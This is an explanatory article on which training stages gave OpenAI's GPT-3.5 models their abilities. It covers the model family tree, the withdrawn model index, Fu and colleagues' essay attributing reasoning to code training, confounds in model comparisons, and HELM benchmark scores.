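# Which stage of training gave GPT-3.5 its abilities: code pretraining, instruction tuning or RLHF

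## Which models make up GPT-3.5, and how was each one trained?

GPT-3.5 is a series of large language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. It succeeded GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts, also called weights). OpenAI tuned a model from the series for conversation and released it to the public as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI added a large amount of computer code to the training data, tuned models on instructions paired with good responses, and trained them to produce responses that human raters preferred.

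OpenAI published little about which change in training produced which ability. But it sold access to models from different stages of training through its API, which lets other people's software send text to a model and get text back, so outside researchers could compare them. If two models differed by a single stage of training, a gap between their test scores was evidence about that stage. These comparisons require a reliable account of how OpenAI made each model, and for GPT-3.5 most of that account comes from one short page of documentation that the company has since taken down.

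### Stages of training and ways of testing

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. That is, it learns p(wₙ | w₁ w₂ … wₙ₋₁), the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. For example, a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

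A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. It continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that presented OpenAI's instruction-following models, attributes part of GPT-3's bad output to its training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than carry out a user's request. In one example, GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This was a reasonable prediction, since a page with one such exercise probably has others. The tuned model began to explain the moon landing.

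In a zero-shot test, the prompt (the text that goes into the model) contains only the task, such as a film review and the question of whether it is positive or negative. A few-shot test puts a handful of solved examples first, such as three reviews with their labels. Few-shot prompts rely on in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from the examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown three dates rewritten from the style of "5 March 2021" to "2021-03-05" will usually convert a fourth without being told the rule. The choice of test matters a good deal when the models come from different stages of training. A base model may need the examples to work out what the user wants, so a zero-shot test can make it look less able than it is.

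Chain-of-thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Suppose three pens cost £2 and the question is what twelve cost. A direct answer is "£8". A chain-of-thought answer is "Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs £2, so the total is £8." A user can prompt for this by asking for the steps or by including a worked solution that shows them.

Instruction tuning is further supervised training on instructions paired with good responses, which the model learns to produce. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example of what users ask for. A contractor writes a good list, and the prompt and list together make one training example. For FLAN and T0, two instruction-tuned models from outside OpenAI, developers built examples more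 cheaply by adding an instruction to each task in public test collections.

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is OpenAI's form of instruction tuning. It trains a model on responses that people wrote and on model responses, but only those that human raters scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses the other three. Raters rank several responses to the same prompt, and the rankings train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because RLHF scores whatever the model writes, including bad responses, the model can learn from its failures, whereas FeedME trains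 it to imitate a fixed set of good texts.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the full procedure that OpenAI applied to GPT-3 to produce its instruction-following models, called InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. OpenAI used these for a first round of supervised tuning. The contractors also ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. It then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier models in OpenAI's web interface, and nearly half of the sample that the contractors categorised asked for open-ended writing. OpenAI estimated that the whole procedure took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Raters preferred the resulting models to GPT-3, though RLHF lowered accuracy on some standard tests.

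### The family tree

OpenAI's model names roughly follow a pattern. "Davinci" was the largest size and "cushman" a smaller one, "text" and "code" indicate the intended use, and the final number is the version. The table lists the models in order of release. Where OpenAI described a model only as an "improvement on" another, the table quotes those words, because the phrase does not establish that one model was built from the other.

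| Model | Release | Parent | Training method that OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | None | Pretraining; this is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | davinci | Supervised tuning on human demonstrations |
| code-cushman-001 (Codex) | 2021 | A GPT-3 model | Further training on code; 12 billion parameters |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | davinci | FeedME |
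| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Unknown | Pretraining on a blend of text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | "Improvement on" text-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | An unnamed GPT-3.5 model | RLHF with PPO, on ranked conversations |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | "Improvement on" text-davinci-003 | Optimization for chat, with no method named |

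The January 2021 date for davinci-instruct-beta is an inference. OpenAI said in a footnote that it deployed an early InstructGPT model that month. Ouyang and colleagues write that the early versions learned from demonstrations alone, which is consistent with davinci-instruct-beta.

OpenAI began training this family of models on code with Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, is the company's clearest account of code training from these years. The researchers took a GPT-3 model, already trained on text, and continued its training on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Outsiders therefore know the order of training and the amount of code for this model, but know neither for the larger Codex models. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) reports that by late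 2021 the API offered a "Davinci Codex" model alongside the cushman one. OpenAI did not match it to any paper.

OpenAI released code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 together on 15 March 2022, according to the date in the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. It offered code-davinci-002 for programming and text-davinci-002 for prose. It became public only months later that code-davinci-002 was the base of text-davinci-002. This set off much of the later argument about code, because every GPT-3.5 model that impressed people with its writing or reasoning apparently descended from a model that OpenAI recommended for completing programs.

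*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests six of the models and includes a widely used version of the tree, drawn from OpenAI's documentation. A dashed arrow connects GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 because OpenAI never explained how the training of the two series differed. There is evidence that OpenAI did not build code-davinci-002 on the original GPT-3. The tree wrongly describes code-cushman-001 as davinci with further training on code. Code-cushman-001 has 12 billion parameters and davinci has 175 billion, so the smaller model must have started from a smaller GPT-3.

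ChatGPT's base model is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it had tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that "finished training in early 2022", but did not name the model. It could be code-davinci-002 or text-davinci-002, which both came out in March 2022. According to OpenAI's outline of the tuning, human trainers held conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI then selected messages the model had written, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, tuned the chatbot against that model with PPO, and repeated the process several times. The API version, gpt-3.5-turbo, came out in March 2023 at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues, like most researchers who tested it, treat it as the same model as ChatGPT.

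Three pairs of models in this table could help isolate the effect of each stage: davinci and code-davinci-002 for the change in pretraining, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 for instruction tuning, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 for RLHF. The second pair gives the clearest comparison, because text-davinci-002 is the only model for which OpenAI disclosed both the starting model and the training method. Between davinci and code-davinci-002, OpenAI may have changed the text, the amount of training and the model's size as well as the code. The starting model for text-davinci-003 could have been text-davinci-002 or an unreleased supervised model. If it was an unreleased model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differ by more than RLHF.

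### OpenAI's model index and its gaps

Most of the right-hand half of the table comes from "Model index for researchers", a page that OpenAI published around the launch of ChatGPT. The name GPT-3.5 had not been public until then. On 6 December 2022, the trade publication AIwire (2022) noted that ChatGPT was a tuned version of "an update that the company had not previously announced". In the index, OpenAI defined GPT-3.5 as the models trained on "a blend of text and code" from before October 2021, identified code-davinci-002 as the base model, and listed the others as its successors.

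Users could not have known this. In March 2022 OpenAI had introduced text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as the latest versions of "GPT-3 and Codex", so for eight months people took text-davinci-002 for a GPT-3 model with better tuning. Even after the correction, the technology site The Decoder called text-davinci-003 OpenAI's "latest GPT-3 model" in its *GPT-3.5* headline. A 2022 result labelled "GPT-3" may therefore come from the 2020 model or from one with a different base and a great deal of code in its training, and readers need the exact model name to tell which.

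The index also cleared up a misunderstanding about RLHF. Because the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF and OpenAI called its API models InstructGPT, many people concluded that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had said in a footnote to the January 2022 blog post that the API models used a "similar but slightly different training method", but didn't describe that method until it published the index. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of summarization, reproduces the two most important entries, which list FeedME for text-davinci-002 and PPO with reward models for text-davinci-003. Outsiders who blamed RLHF for the quirks of text-davinci-002 during most of 2022 were therefore blaming a method that OpenAI had not directly applied to it.

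A fuller copy of the index survives in Chinese translation on cfanz.cn, a blogging site. It includes OpenAI's explanation that FeedME models, such as text-davinci-002, learn from the best completions of all the company's models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate their outputs and could have picked up part of what RLHF teaches without being trained with it directly. OpenAI did not list the models that supplied the samples. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of RLHF by comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003.

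The same copy has a table that pairs models in OpenAI's papers with the closest models on the API. GPT-3 from the 2020 paper corresponds to davinci, the 12-billion-parameter Codex to code-cushman-001, and the supervised model from the InstructGPT paper to davinci-instruct-beta. OpenAI wrote that the API had no close match for the InstructGPT models trained with RLHF, at any of their three sizes. Outsiders using the API were therefore testing different models from those in OpenAI's published RLHF experiments. Even for the matched pairs, OpenAI cautioned that small differences could prevent exact replication of the papers.

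The details OpenAI left out are at least as important for the argument about stages. That table lists no size for any GPT-3.5 model, so Ye and colleagues, like everyone outside the company, were guessing when they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo did worse on some tasks because it was smaller. OpenAI also didn't disclose how much compute went into training, and more compute alone could explain a better model.

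OpenAI also hasn't published the proportion of code in the training data. Its model descriptions, which Ye and colleagues repeat, refer to "billions of lines of source code" from public sources but don't give the amount of text, so code could have made up a twentieth of the blend or half of it. The order of training is unclear too. The word "blend" suggests that text and code went in together, unlike in the first Codex, but OpenAI published no schedule, and a model trained on code throughout may learn different things from one trained on it at the end.

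OpenAI did not publish the tuning data. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-001 did about as well as its successors on reading comprehension but poorly on labelling parts of speech and picking out names. They suspect that a model does better on the kinds of task included in its supervised tuning, but they could not check this because the documentation does not identify the tasks. OpenAI also stated in the index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so two models with the same training method might have learned from different data. Even text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, both FeedME models, may therefore differ in their tuning data as well as their base model.

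### The withdrawal of the models

None of these models is still available through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI shut down the Codex models first, with three days' notice. Its *Deprecations* page dates the announcement 20 March 2023 and the shutdown 23 March. The page lists code-davinci-002 again among the base models shut down on 4 January 2024, without explaining the two dates. OpenAI also shut down davinci and text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 that day. The notice to customers, which a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum under the heading *PSA*, adds davinci-instruct-beta. Microsoft, which sold the same models through Azure, let existing customers keep theirs somewhat longer. Its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* page gives 14 June 2024 as the end date for code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

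The chat models lasted longer, though their versions changed. OpenAI retired the original gpt-3.5-turbo snapshot of March 2023 on 13 September 2024 and scheduled the last snapshot for retirement on 23 October 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI's *All models* marked GPT-3.5 Turbo as shut down. OpenAI says customers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but this does not provide open access. OpenAI also removed the model index, but its contents survive in copies, translations and the appendices of papers.

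Researchers had anticipated part of this problem. *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (2023) used text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 and avoided ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI had announced continuing updates to both. Within eight months, however, OpenAI had removed the two stable models from its own API.

Researchers therefore cannot extend the early comparisons with new prompts, more tests or larger samples. They can only reanalyse the scores and any saved outputs. This especially limits what they can learn about code-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 examples from each dataset, but tested text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on the full datasets, and the public can no longer run code-davinci-002 on the remaining examples.

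In August 2023 OpenAI released davinci-002, a base model without instruction tuning, to replace its older base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats it as a relatively clean example of a model before alignment, since the training data of newer base models may include the output of other language models. But *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) acknowledges that it is "not exactly the original GPT-3", and OpenAI's *davinci-002* page gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year after the GPT-3 paper. Its scores therefore cannot replace missing results for davinci or code-davinci-002. OpenAI has now shut down davinci-002 too.

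## Which abilities did the first analysis assign to which stage of training?

Eleven days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a long web essay in which they tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities to the stages of its training. They wrote it while working at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and drew on OpenAI's model index, published test results and users' impressions of the models. They hoped it would help open-source developers reproduce GPT-3.5. Yao Fu, then at the University of Edinburgh, released the essay on 11 December 2022 after three days of writing and revised it until May 2023, with some revisions changing the argument.

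### The mapping

| Ability | Stage | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next token |
| World knowledge | Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of text, stored in 175 billion parameters |
| In-context learning | Pretraining | Cause unknown |
| Following instructions | Instruction tuning | This is what the tuning teaches directly |
| Handling new kinds of task | Instruction tuning on many kinds of task | Results from FLAN, T0 and similar models |
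| Writing and understanding code | Training on code | This is what the code teaches directly |
| Complex reasoning with chain-of-thought | Probably training on code | Comparisons between models |
| Long, detailed and balanced answers | RLHF | Differences between text-davinci-002 and the models after it |
| Refusing improper or unanswerable questions | RLHF | The same differences |
| Keeping track of a conversation | RLHF on dialogue | ChatGPT's behaviour |

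Fu and colleagues were least able to explain in-context learning. They noted that there was little research on the question, but guessed that the ability arose because GPT-3's pretraining data often contained several instances of the same task in a row. A vocabulary list, for instance, pairs one French word after another with its English translation, and a model that picks up the pattern will predict the next pair better.

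They also thought tuning weakened some abilities. They considered code-davinci-002 probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language, even though OpenAI offered it for programming. It did best when the prompt contained worked examples. Text-davinci-002 did worse than code-davinci-002 on such prompts, but better when there were no examples. Text-davinci-003 recovered some of the lost in-context learning, while ChatGPT seemed to have lost nearly all of it in exchange for handling dialogue. The essay calls such losses the "alignment tax", OpenAI's term.

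The authors thought the recovery in text-davinci-003 came from mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, as OpenAI had described in the InstructGPT paper, rather than from RLHF itself. This is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI never confirmed that it trained text-davinci-003 with the same mixture.

The evidence was weakest for the abilities assigned to RLHF. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were less than a month old, and OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT through its API, so researchers could not easily run standard tests on it. Fu and colleagues said they were relying on the community's collective experience. For example, people had noticed that ChatGPT gave short answers only when asked for a single sentence. Some refusals of improper questions came from a separate content filter, which makes it hard to say how many came from the model. Fu and colleagues were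 most surprised that ChatGPT declined questions about events after its training data ended, because OpenAI had not designed RLHF to teach a model the limits of its knowledge. They attributed this behaviour to RLHF because it was the most prominent known difference from text-davinci-002. But OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT on conversations, which could have produced some of the same behaviour.

### How sure the authors were

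At the end of the essay, the authors graded four of their claims by strength of evidence. A "conclusion" had a lot of supporting evidence, a "hypothesis" had some but not enough, and an "educated guess" had no hard evidence, only factors that suggested it.

- Instruction tuning on many kinds of task lets a model handle new ones: a conclusion, supported by at least four papers.
- Complex reasoning comes from training on code: a hypothesis that they tended to believe.
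- GPT-3.5 started from a larger base model than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3: an educated guess.
- Instruction tuning and RLHF unlock abilities that the base model already has and do not add new ones: a "strong assumption" in the Chinese translation of 18 December 2022, and in the later English text a "strong hypothesis" that was hard not to believe.

Fu and colleagues were surprisingly confident that tuning unlocked abilities rather than creating them, since they relied mainly on one indirect argument about quantity. They reasoned that tuning involved too little training to have created the abilities. OpenAI reported about 77,000 prompts for the whole InstructGPT procedure, a tiny amount next to the pretraining data. Google used only 0.4% as much computing power to instruction-tune its PaLM model into Flan-PaLM as to pretrain it. Code was different, because pretraining included enough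 of it to teach a model something new.

This makes it plausible that instruction tuning unlocked existing abilities, but the size of a dataset isn't enough to tell what a model can learn from it. Also, the 77,000 prompts come from the InstructGPT experiments, and OpenAI did not disclose how much data it used to tune text-davinci-002. Researchers later tested the claim directly, as a later section describes. *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fu's doctoral thesis (2025), still describes instruction tuning as unlocking abilities. A footnote explains that the word reflects a tendency to see them as already present in the base model.

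### The argument for code

Fu and colleagues first came to suspect code training as the source of chain-of-thought reasoning by a process of elimination. According to their essay, OpenAI had not trained the original GPT-3 on code, and the model could not do this kind of reasoning. In the first version of the essay, text-davinci-001 could not do it either, despite its instruction tuning, while code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 could. Fu and colleagues saw two major differences between the earlier and later models, instruction tuning and training on code. Because text-davinci-001 apparently lacked the ability even with instruction tuning, code became their "number one suspect".

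Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google Brain, then corrected the claim about text-davinci-001. The model could do chain-of-thought, but significantly worse than the later models, as the first version of the original chain-of-thought paper had reported. The essay credits Zhou with the correction but keeps its conclusion. The correction weakens the argument more than the small change of wording suggests, because if a model without the extra code can reason step by step at all, code is not necessary for the ability. Only the improvement remains to be explained, and almost anything that makes a model better could have caused it, including more training, better text or a larger size.

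The premise about GPT-3 also needs qualifying, because its training data presumably included some code from web pages. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in the Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, that GPT-3 could already write simple Python programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. But GPT-3 solved none of the 164 programming problems in their test, while the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. In a revised passage, Fu and colleagues themselves describe the training of the "001" models as a mixture of mainly text or mainly code, so the comparison is between models trained on a little code and models trained on a lot.

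They supported the elimination argument with several other observations. The most persuasive is that text-davinci-001 sometimes did worse at chain-of-thought than code-cushman-001, a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained on code. A larger model would normally do better, so size can't explain that result, but instruction tuning might. Chain-of-thought prompts usually contain worked solutions, so they depend on in-context learning, which the authors believed instruction tuning had damaged in text-davinci-002. If it had also damaged in-context learning in text-davinci-001, part of that model's deficit came from the tuning and not from a lack of code. Davinci had no such tuning, so it would have been a fairer comparison for code-cushman-001.

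The authors also cited HELM, Stanford's large comparison of language models, which found strong reasoning in models trained on code, including code-cushman-001. The HELM paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), cautions that its authors asked OpenAI about the training and size of the Codex models but received no formal confirmation. This left some uncertainty about what the models' training had involved besides code.

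Google's PaLM was the only example from outside OpenAI. Its pretraining data included some code (the essay gives 5% in one place and 8% in another), and it could do chain-of-thought. But PaLM has 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and there was no version without code to compare it with.

The first Codex dataset contained 159 GB of Python, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's 570 GB of training text, which is enough to make a large effect plausible. But we can't tell from this how much code went into code-davinci-002, the model whose reasoning the authors wanted to explain. They also cited their own institute's result that code-davinci-002 was the best model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, when the prompt contained complex worked solutions. This is good evidence that the model could reason, but not of where the ability came from.

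*Code*, an Interconnects newsletter article on code and language models, quotes a version of the essay that also reports chain-of-thought in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, supposedly based on a 12-billion-parameter model. This adds little to the evidence from code-cushman-001, since Chen and colleagues say that descendants of their early Codex models powered both Copilot and the Codex models on the API.

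The essay also suggests why code might help. Procedural programming resembles solving a task step by step, and object-oriented programming resembles breaking a complex task into simpler ones. Peter Liu of Google Brain suggested that code might also teach a model to use distant parts of its input, which a long solution requires. The next word of ordinary prose usually depends on the few words before it, whereas a programmer may have to close a bracket opened many lines earlier or call a function defined at the top of the file. The authors left this idea for others to test.

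Most of these observations involve a handful of related OpenAI models, so they are not independent evidence. If something other than code made OpenAI's newer models better at reasoning, that could explain several of the results at once. Fu and colleagues called all their observations correlations, wrote that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause, and described the source of chain-of-thought as an open research problem. Interconnects called the evidence interesting but circumstantial.

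### What else changed between davinci and code-davinci-002

Comparing davinci with code-davinci-002 doesn't isolate the effect of code, because OpenAI also changed many other things between the two models. The table lists the code and these confounds, the other differences that could explain a gap in performance.

| Feature | davinci | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the training data | A little, presumably from web pages | Billions of lines; share undisclosed |
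| Most recent training text | 2019 | 2021 |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Training to fill gaps in a text | None known | Yes |
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Undisclosed |
| Training system | OpenAI's system of 2020 | Probably a rebuilt one |
| Instruction data | None known | Possible |

Some of these differences matter mainly because they bear on whether code-davinci-002 began as davinci. If OpenAI had continued training davinci on code, as it did with smaller models for the first Codex, the two would at least have had the same size and early training. If it trained a new model from scratch, they could differ in any way. The answer also mattered to people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3.5. Meta had released OPT, an open model built to resemble GPT-3. If GPT-3.5 was GPT-3 with more training, developers could hope to reproduce it by training OPT on code and instructions.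 If OpenAI had started from a different model, that plan might fail.

Fu and colleagues thought it highly likely that code-davinci-002 had a different base model from davinci, mainly because it had more recent training data and a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The training data is weaker evidence than the context window, since OpenAI could have continued training davinci on newer text. GPT-3 has a learned set of numbers for each of its 2,048 token positions and nothing learned for position 2,049, and models of this kind do badly when users simply give them longer inputs. Fu and colleagues, who revised their figure for code-davinci-002's window from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, asked how OpenAI could have extended the window if it had started from davinci. Further training on long documents is one possible answer, so the argument does not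 rule davinci out.

Evidence that they did not mention makes a new model more likely. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes some of the early work behind code-davinci-002's ability to fill a gap in a text, such as a missing line in the middle of a program. An ordinary GPT model predicts each token only from the text before it. To teach it to also use the text after a gap, the researchers cut training documents into three parts and moved the middle part to the end. The model still predicts one token after another, but the text from both sides of the gap now comes before the part that fills it.

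Across eight model sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, models that learned to fill gaps by training on rearranged documents half of the time predicted ordinary text and code as well as models that never trained on them. The skill was harder to add after pretraining. Bavarian and colleagues took a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had trained on 100 billion tokens without rearranged documents and tried 16 ways of tuning it to fill gaps. Only one matched a model that had learned the skill in pretraining, and it required another 50 billion tokens, with 90% of the documents rearranged and the learning rate as high as in pretraining. Code-davinci-002 solved 74% of problems with a randomly placed gap in a program, compared with 55% for the best of the 6.9-billion-parameter test models.

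OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to build in gap-filling from the start, which suggests that it pretrained a new model. It may instead have tuned an existing one, since a little tuning does give a model some ability to fill gaps, and OpenAI could have afforded a lot of tuning. The same experiments suggest that gap-filling is not a serious alternative to code as an explanation for better reasoning, since it left ordinary prediction unchanged.

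In their test models, Bavarian and colleagues also replaced GPT-3's learned position numbers with relative attention, which represents how far apart two tokens are, because it improved performance. If OpenAI did the same in code-davinci-002, that would resolve the essay's puzzle about the context window, but it would also mean that the model has a different architecture from davinci. OpenAI has not said which method it used.

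OpenAI also had little to gain from reusing davinci for code. Chen and colleagues had expected a model already trained on English text to become better at programming than one trained from scratch. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 did not improve the final result, perhaps because the code dataset was so large. It only made training converge faster.

The most direct evidence came in March 2023, when OpenAI wrote in *GPT-4*, its launch announcement for that model, that it had rebuilt its entire deep learning system over the previous two years and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run". The date fits code-davinci-002, which came out in March 2022. The announcement doesn't name the model or rule out the reuse of older weights, but the obvious reading is that GPT-3.5 was a new training run on a new system. The essay's educated guess that the base model was not davinci was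 probably right.

The other half of the guess, that the new model was larger, has much less support. Fu and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI could have used a mixture of experts, but they had no evidence that it had. In this design, each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, so developers can add parameters without a matching rise in computation.

The last confound is instruction data, which the first analysis itself raised. It argued that OpenAI had very likely trained code-davinci-002 on text and code and then tuned it on instructions, because code-cushman-001 could reason but was poor at ordinary text, text-davinci-001 was good at ordinary text but poor at reasoning, and code-davinci-002 was good at both. However, OpenAI's index calls code-davinci-002 a base model, and a larger or better-trained model could be good at both without instruction tuning. If code-davinci-002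 was tuned on instructions, the case for code would be weaker, because davinci and code-davinci-002 would differ in both code training and instruction tuning, the two factors the analysis was trying to separate.

### The comparison between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002

Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 avoids most of these problems, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002 with FeedME. The two models therefore have the same size, pretraining text and amount of code. They differ in context window, which OpenAI listed as only about 4,000 tokens for text-davinci-002. On prompts short enough for both models, a reliable difference between them came from the FeedME tuning.

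The essay's claim that tuning improved zero-shot performance and harmed in-context learning is therefore much better supported than its claim about code. Ye and colleagues later found a broadly compatible pattern on tests of language understanding. Text-davinci-002 was better than code-davinci-002 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and at working out what a pronoun refers to, but it was similar or worse on other tasks, particularly when the prompt included examples.

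The comparison measures the effect of OpenAI's tuning data, which may have included outputs from models trained with RLHF, so it can't separate the effect of human demonstrations from that of model-written responses. If code-davinci-002 had already been trained on instruction data, the comparison would also understate the effect of instruction tuning. And since both models had the same training on code, it can't show what that training contributed.

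### The test that the authors proposed

To separate the effects of code training from those of instruction tuning, Fu and colleagues suggested comparing code-cushman-001 with two Google models, T5 and Flan-T5. The three are close in size, at 11 or 12 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues believed their training data was also similar, a cleaned collection of web pages called C4. Comparing Flan-T5 with T5 would show what instruction tuning adds, and comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 would show what code adds. Nobody had made these comparisons at the time.

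The T5 half of this design is sound, because Flan-T5 is T5 with further tuning, so a difference between them reflects that tuning. However, CRFM's *Models*, a list kept by the Stanford centre behind HELM, describes T5 as trained on a mixture of tasks converted into text, so the supposedly untuned baseline had already been trained on tasks. The list describes Flan-T5 as T5 tuned on about 1,800 tasks. Some of the Flan tuning data contained chain-of-thought solutions, so Flan-T5 could have learned step-by-step reasoning from direct examples of it.

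The comparison between T5 and code-cushman-001 has more serious problems, because the two models belong to different families. T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a separate decoder, which writes the output. Google trained it to restore missing stretches of text. GPT models have only a decoder and learn to predict the next token. Bavarian and colleagues list better open-ended writing and in-context learning among the reasons developers of the largest models preferred the GPT design. Those strengths could easily affect a chain-of-thought test, so code-cushman-001 might beat T5 even if training on code made no difference.

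The training data did not match either. Chen and colleagues built their Codex models from GPT-3 models, and by the essay's figures only 60% of GPT-3's training mixture came from web crawls, with the rest from other web text, books and Wikipedia. They then trained Codex on code for 100 billion tokens, so it had more training as well as different data. The design also lacks a model with both code training and instruction tuning, although the authors suspected that this combination made the "002" models so capable.

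A better baseline for code-cushman-001 would have been the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from which OpenAI made it. The two would have had the same architecture and early training, and differed only in the additional training on code. OpenAI had such a pair, and Chen and colleagues compared the two models on programming problems. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison on reasoning, because the API had no original GPT-3 model near that size. CRFM lists the original models at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

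## How did the models score when tested side by side?

HELM, Stanford's comparison of language models, came out in November 2022 and gave 30 models from 12 organizations the same tests. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests and prompts. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests before HELM, and some prominent models had no tests in common.

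HELM tested models on 16 core scenarios, each a task with a particular kind of text, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Where possible, it measured seven things in each scenario: accuracy, calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Another 26 scenarios covered narrower abilities, such as reasoning, and risks.

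Every model received the same prompts, which normally contained five solved examples followed by a question. The researchers used the same five examples for all the questions in a scenario, then repeated the test with two other sets of examples. They asked at most 1,000 questions from each dataset and sent the models 17.4 million queries in total.

HELM tested 30 models, ten of them from OpenAI. The OpenAI models included davinci, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, but not text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-003. HELM therefore provides evidence about GPT-3.5's base model and about FeedME, but not about the effect of RLHF on OpenAI's models.

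### Reasoning and question answering

The table shows accuracy in percent on some of HELM's tests. The logic puzzles are artificial, and in the bracket test a model has to close a series of open brackets in the right order. TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and in HellaSwag a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

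| Test | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.1 | 35.0 | 16 or lower |
| Logic puzzles in ordinary English | 72.7 | 65.1 | 29.4 |
| Logic puzzles in abstract symbols | 55.0 | 47.3 | 40 or lower |
| Closing brackets | 80.2 | 59.4 | 78.4 |
| TruthfulQA | No score | 62.0 | 36.2 |
| MMLU | No score | 57.0 | 49.8 |
| HellaSwag | No score | 81.5 | 81.1 |
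| Factual questions without a source text | No score | 38.9 | 38.5 |

On most of the reasoning tests, code-davinci-002 came first and text-davinci-002 second, with every other model far behind. Text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002 with FeedME tuning, so the two results are not independent. Both indicate that GPT-3.5's base model was much better at reasoning than the other models tested. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2, with 530 billion parameters, also scored no higher than 16% on GSM8K. But the base model differed from davinci in much more than code, so we can't tell from these scores which change was responsible.

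The two leading models have the same pretraining, so the 17-point drop between them on GSM8K is evidence that FeedME made the model worse at solving these problems from examples. The drop on the English logic puzzles is less certain because *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives code-davinci-002's score as 72.7% in its summary but 67.3% in its detailed results. The drop could be almost 8 points or only about 2.

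Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on all nine question-answering scenarios. Its lead was very large on TruthfulQA but less than half a point on HellaSwag and the factual questions. Across all the core scenarios, it beat the other model in more than 90% of head-to-head comparisons. It also did surprisingly badly on some tasks. When deciding whether a paper belongs in a systematic review, it was right 40.8% of the time, while several other models reached 97.5%. That task alone pulled its average on a varied set of classification problems down to 66.7%, slightly below davinci's 67.5%.

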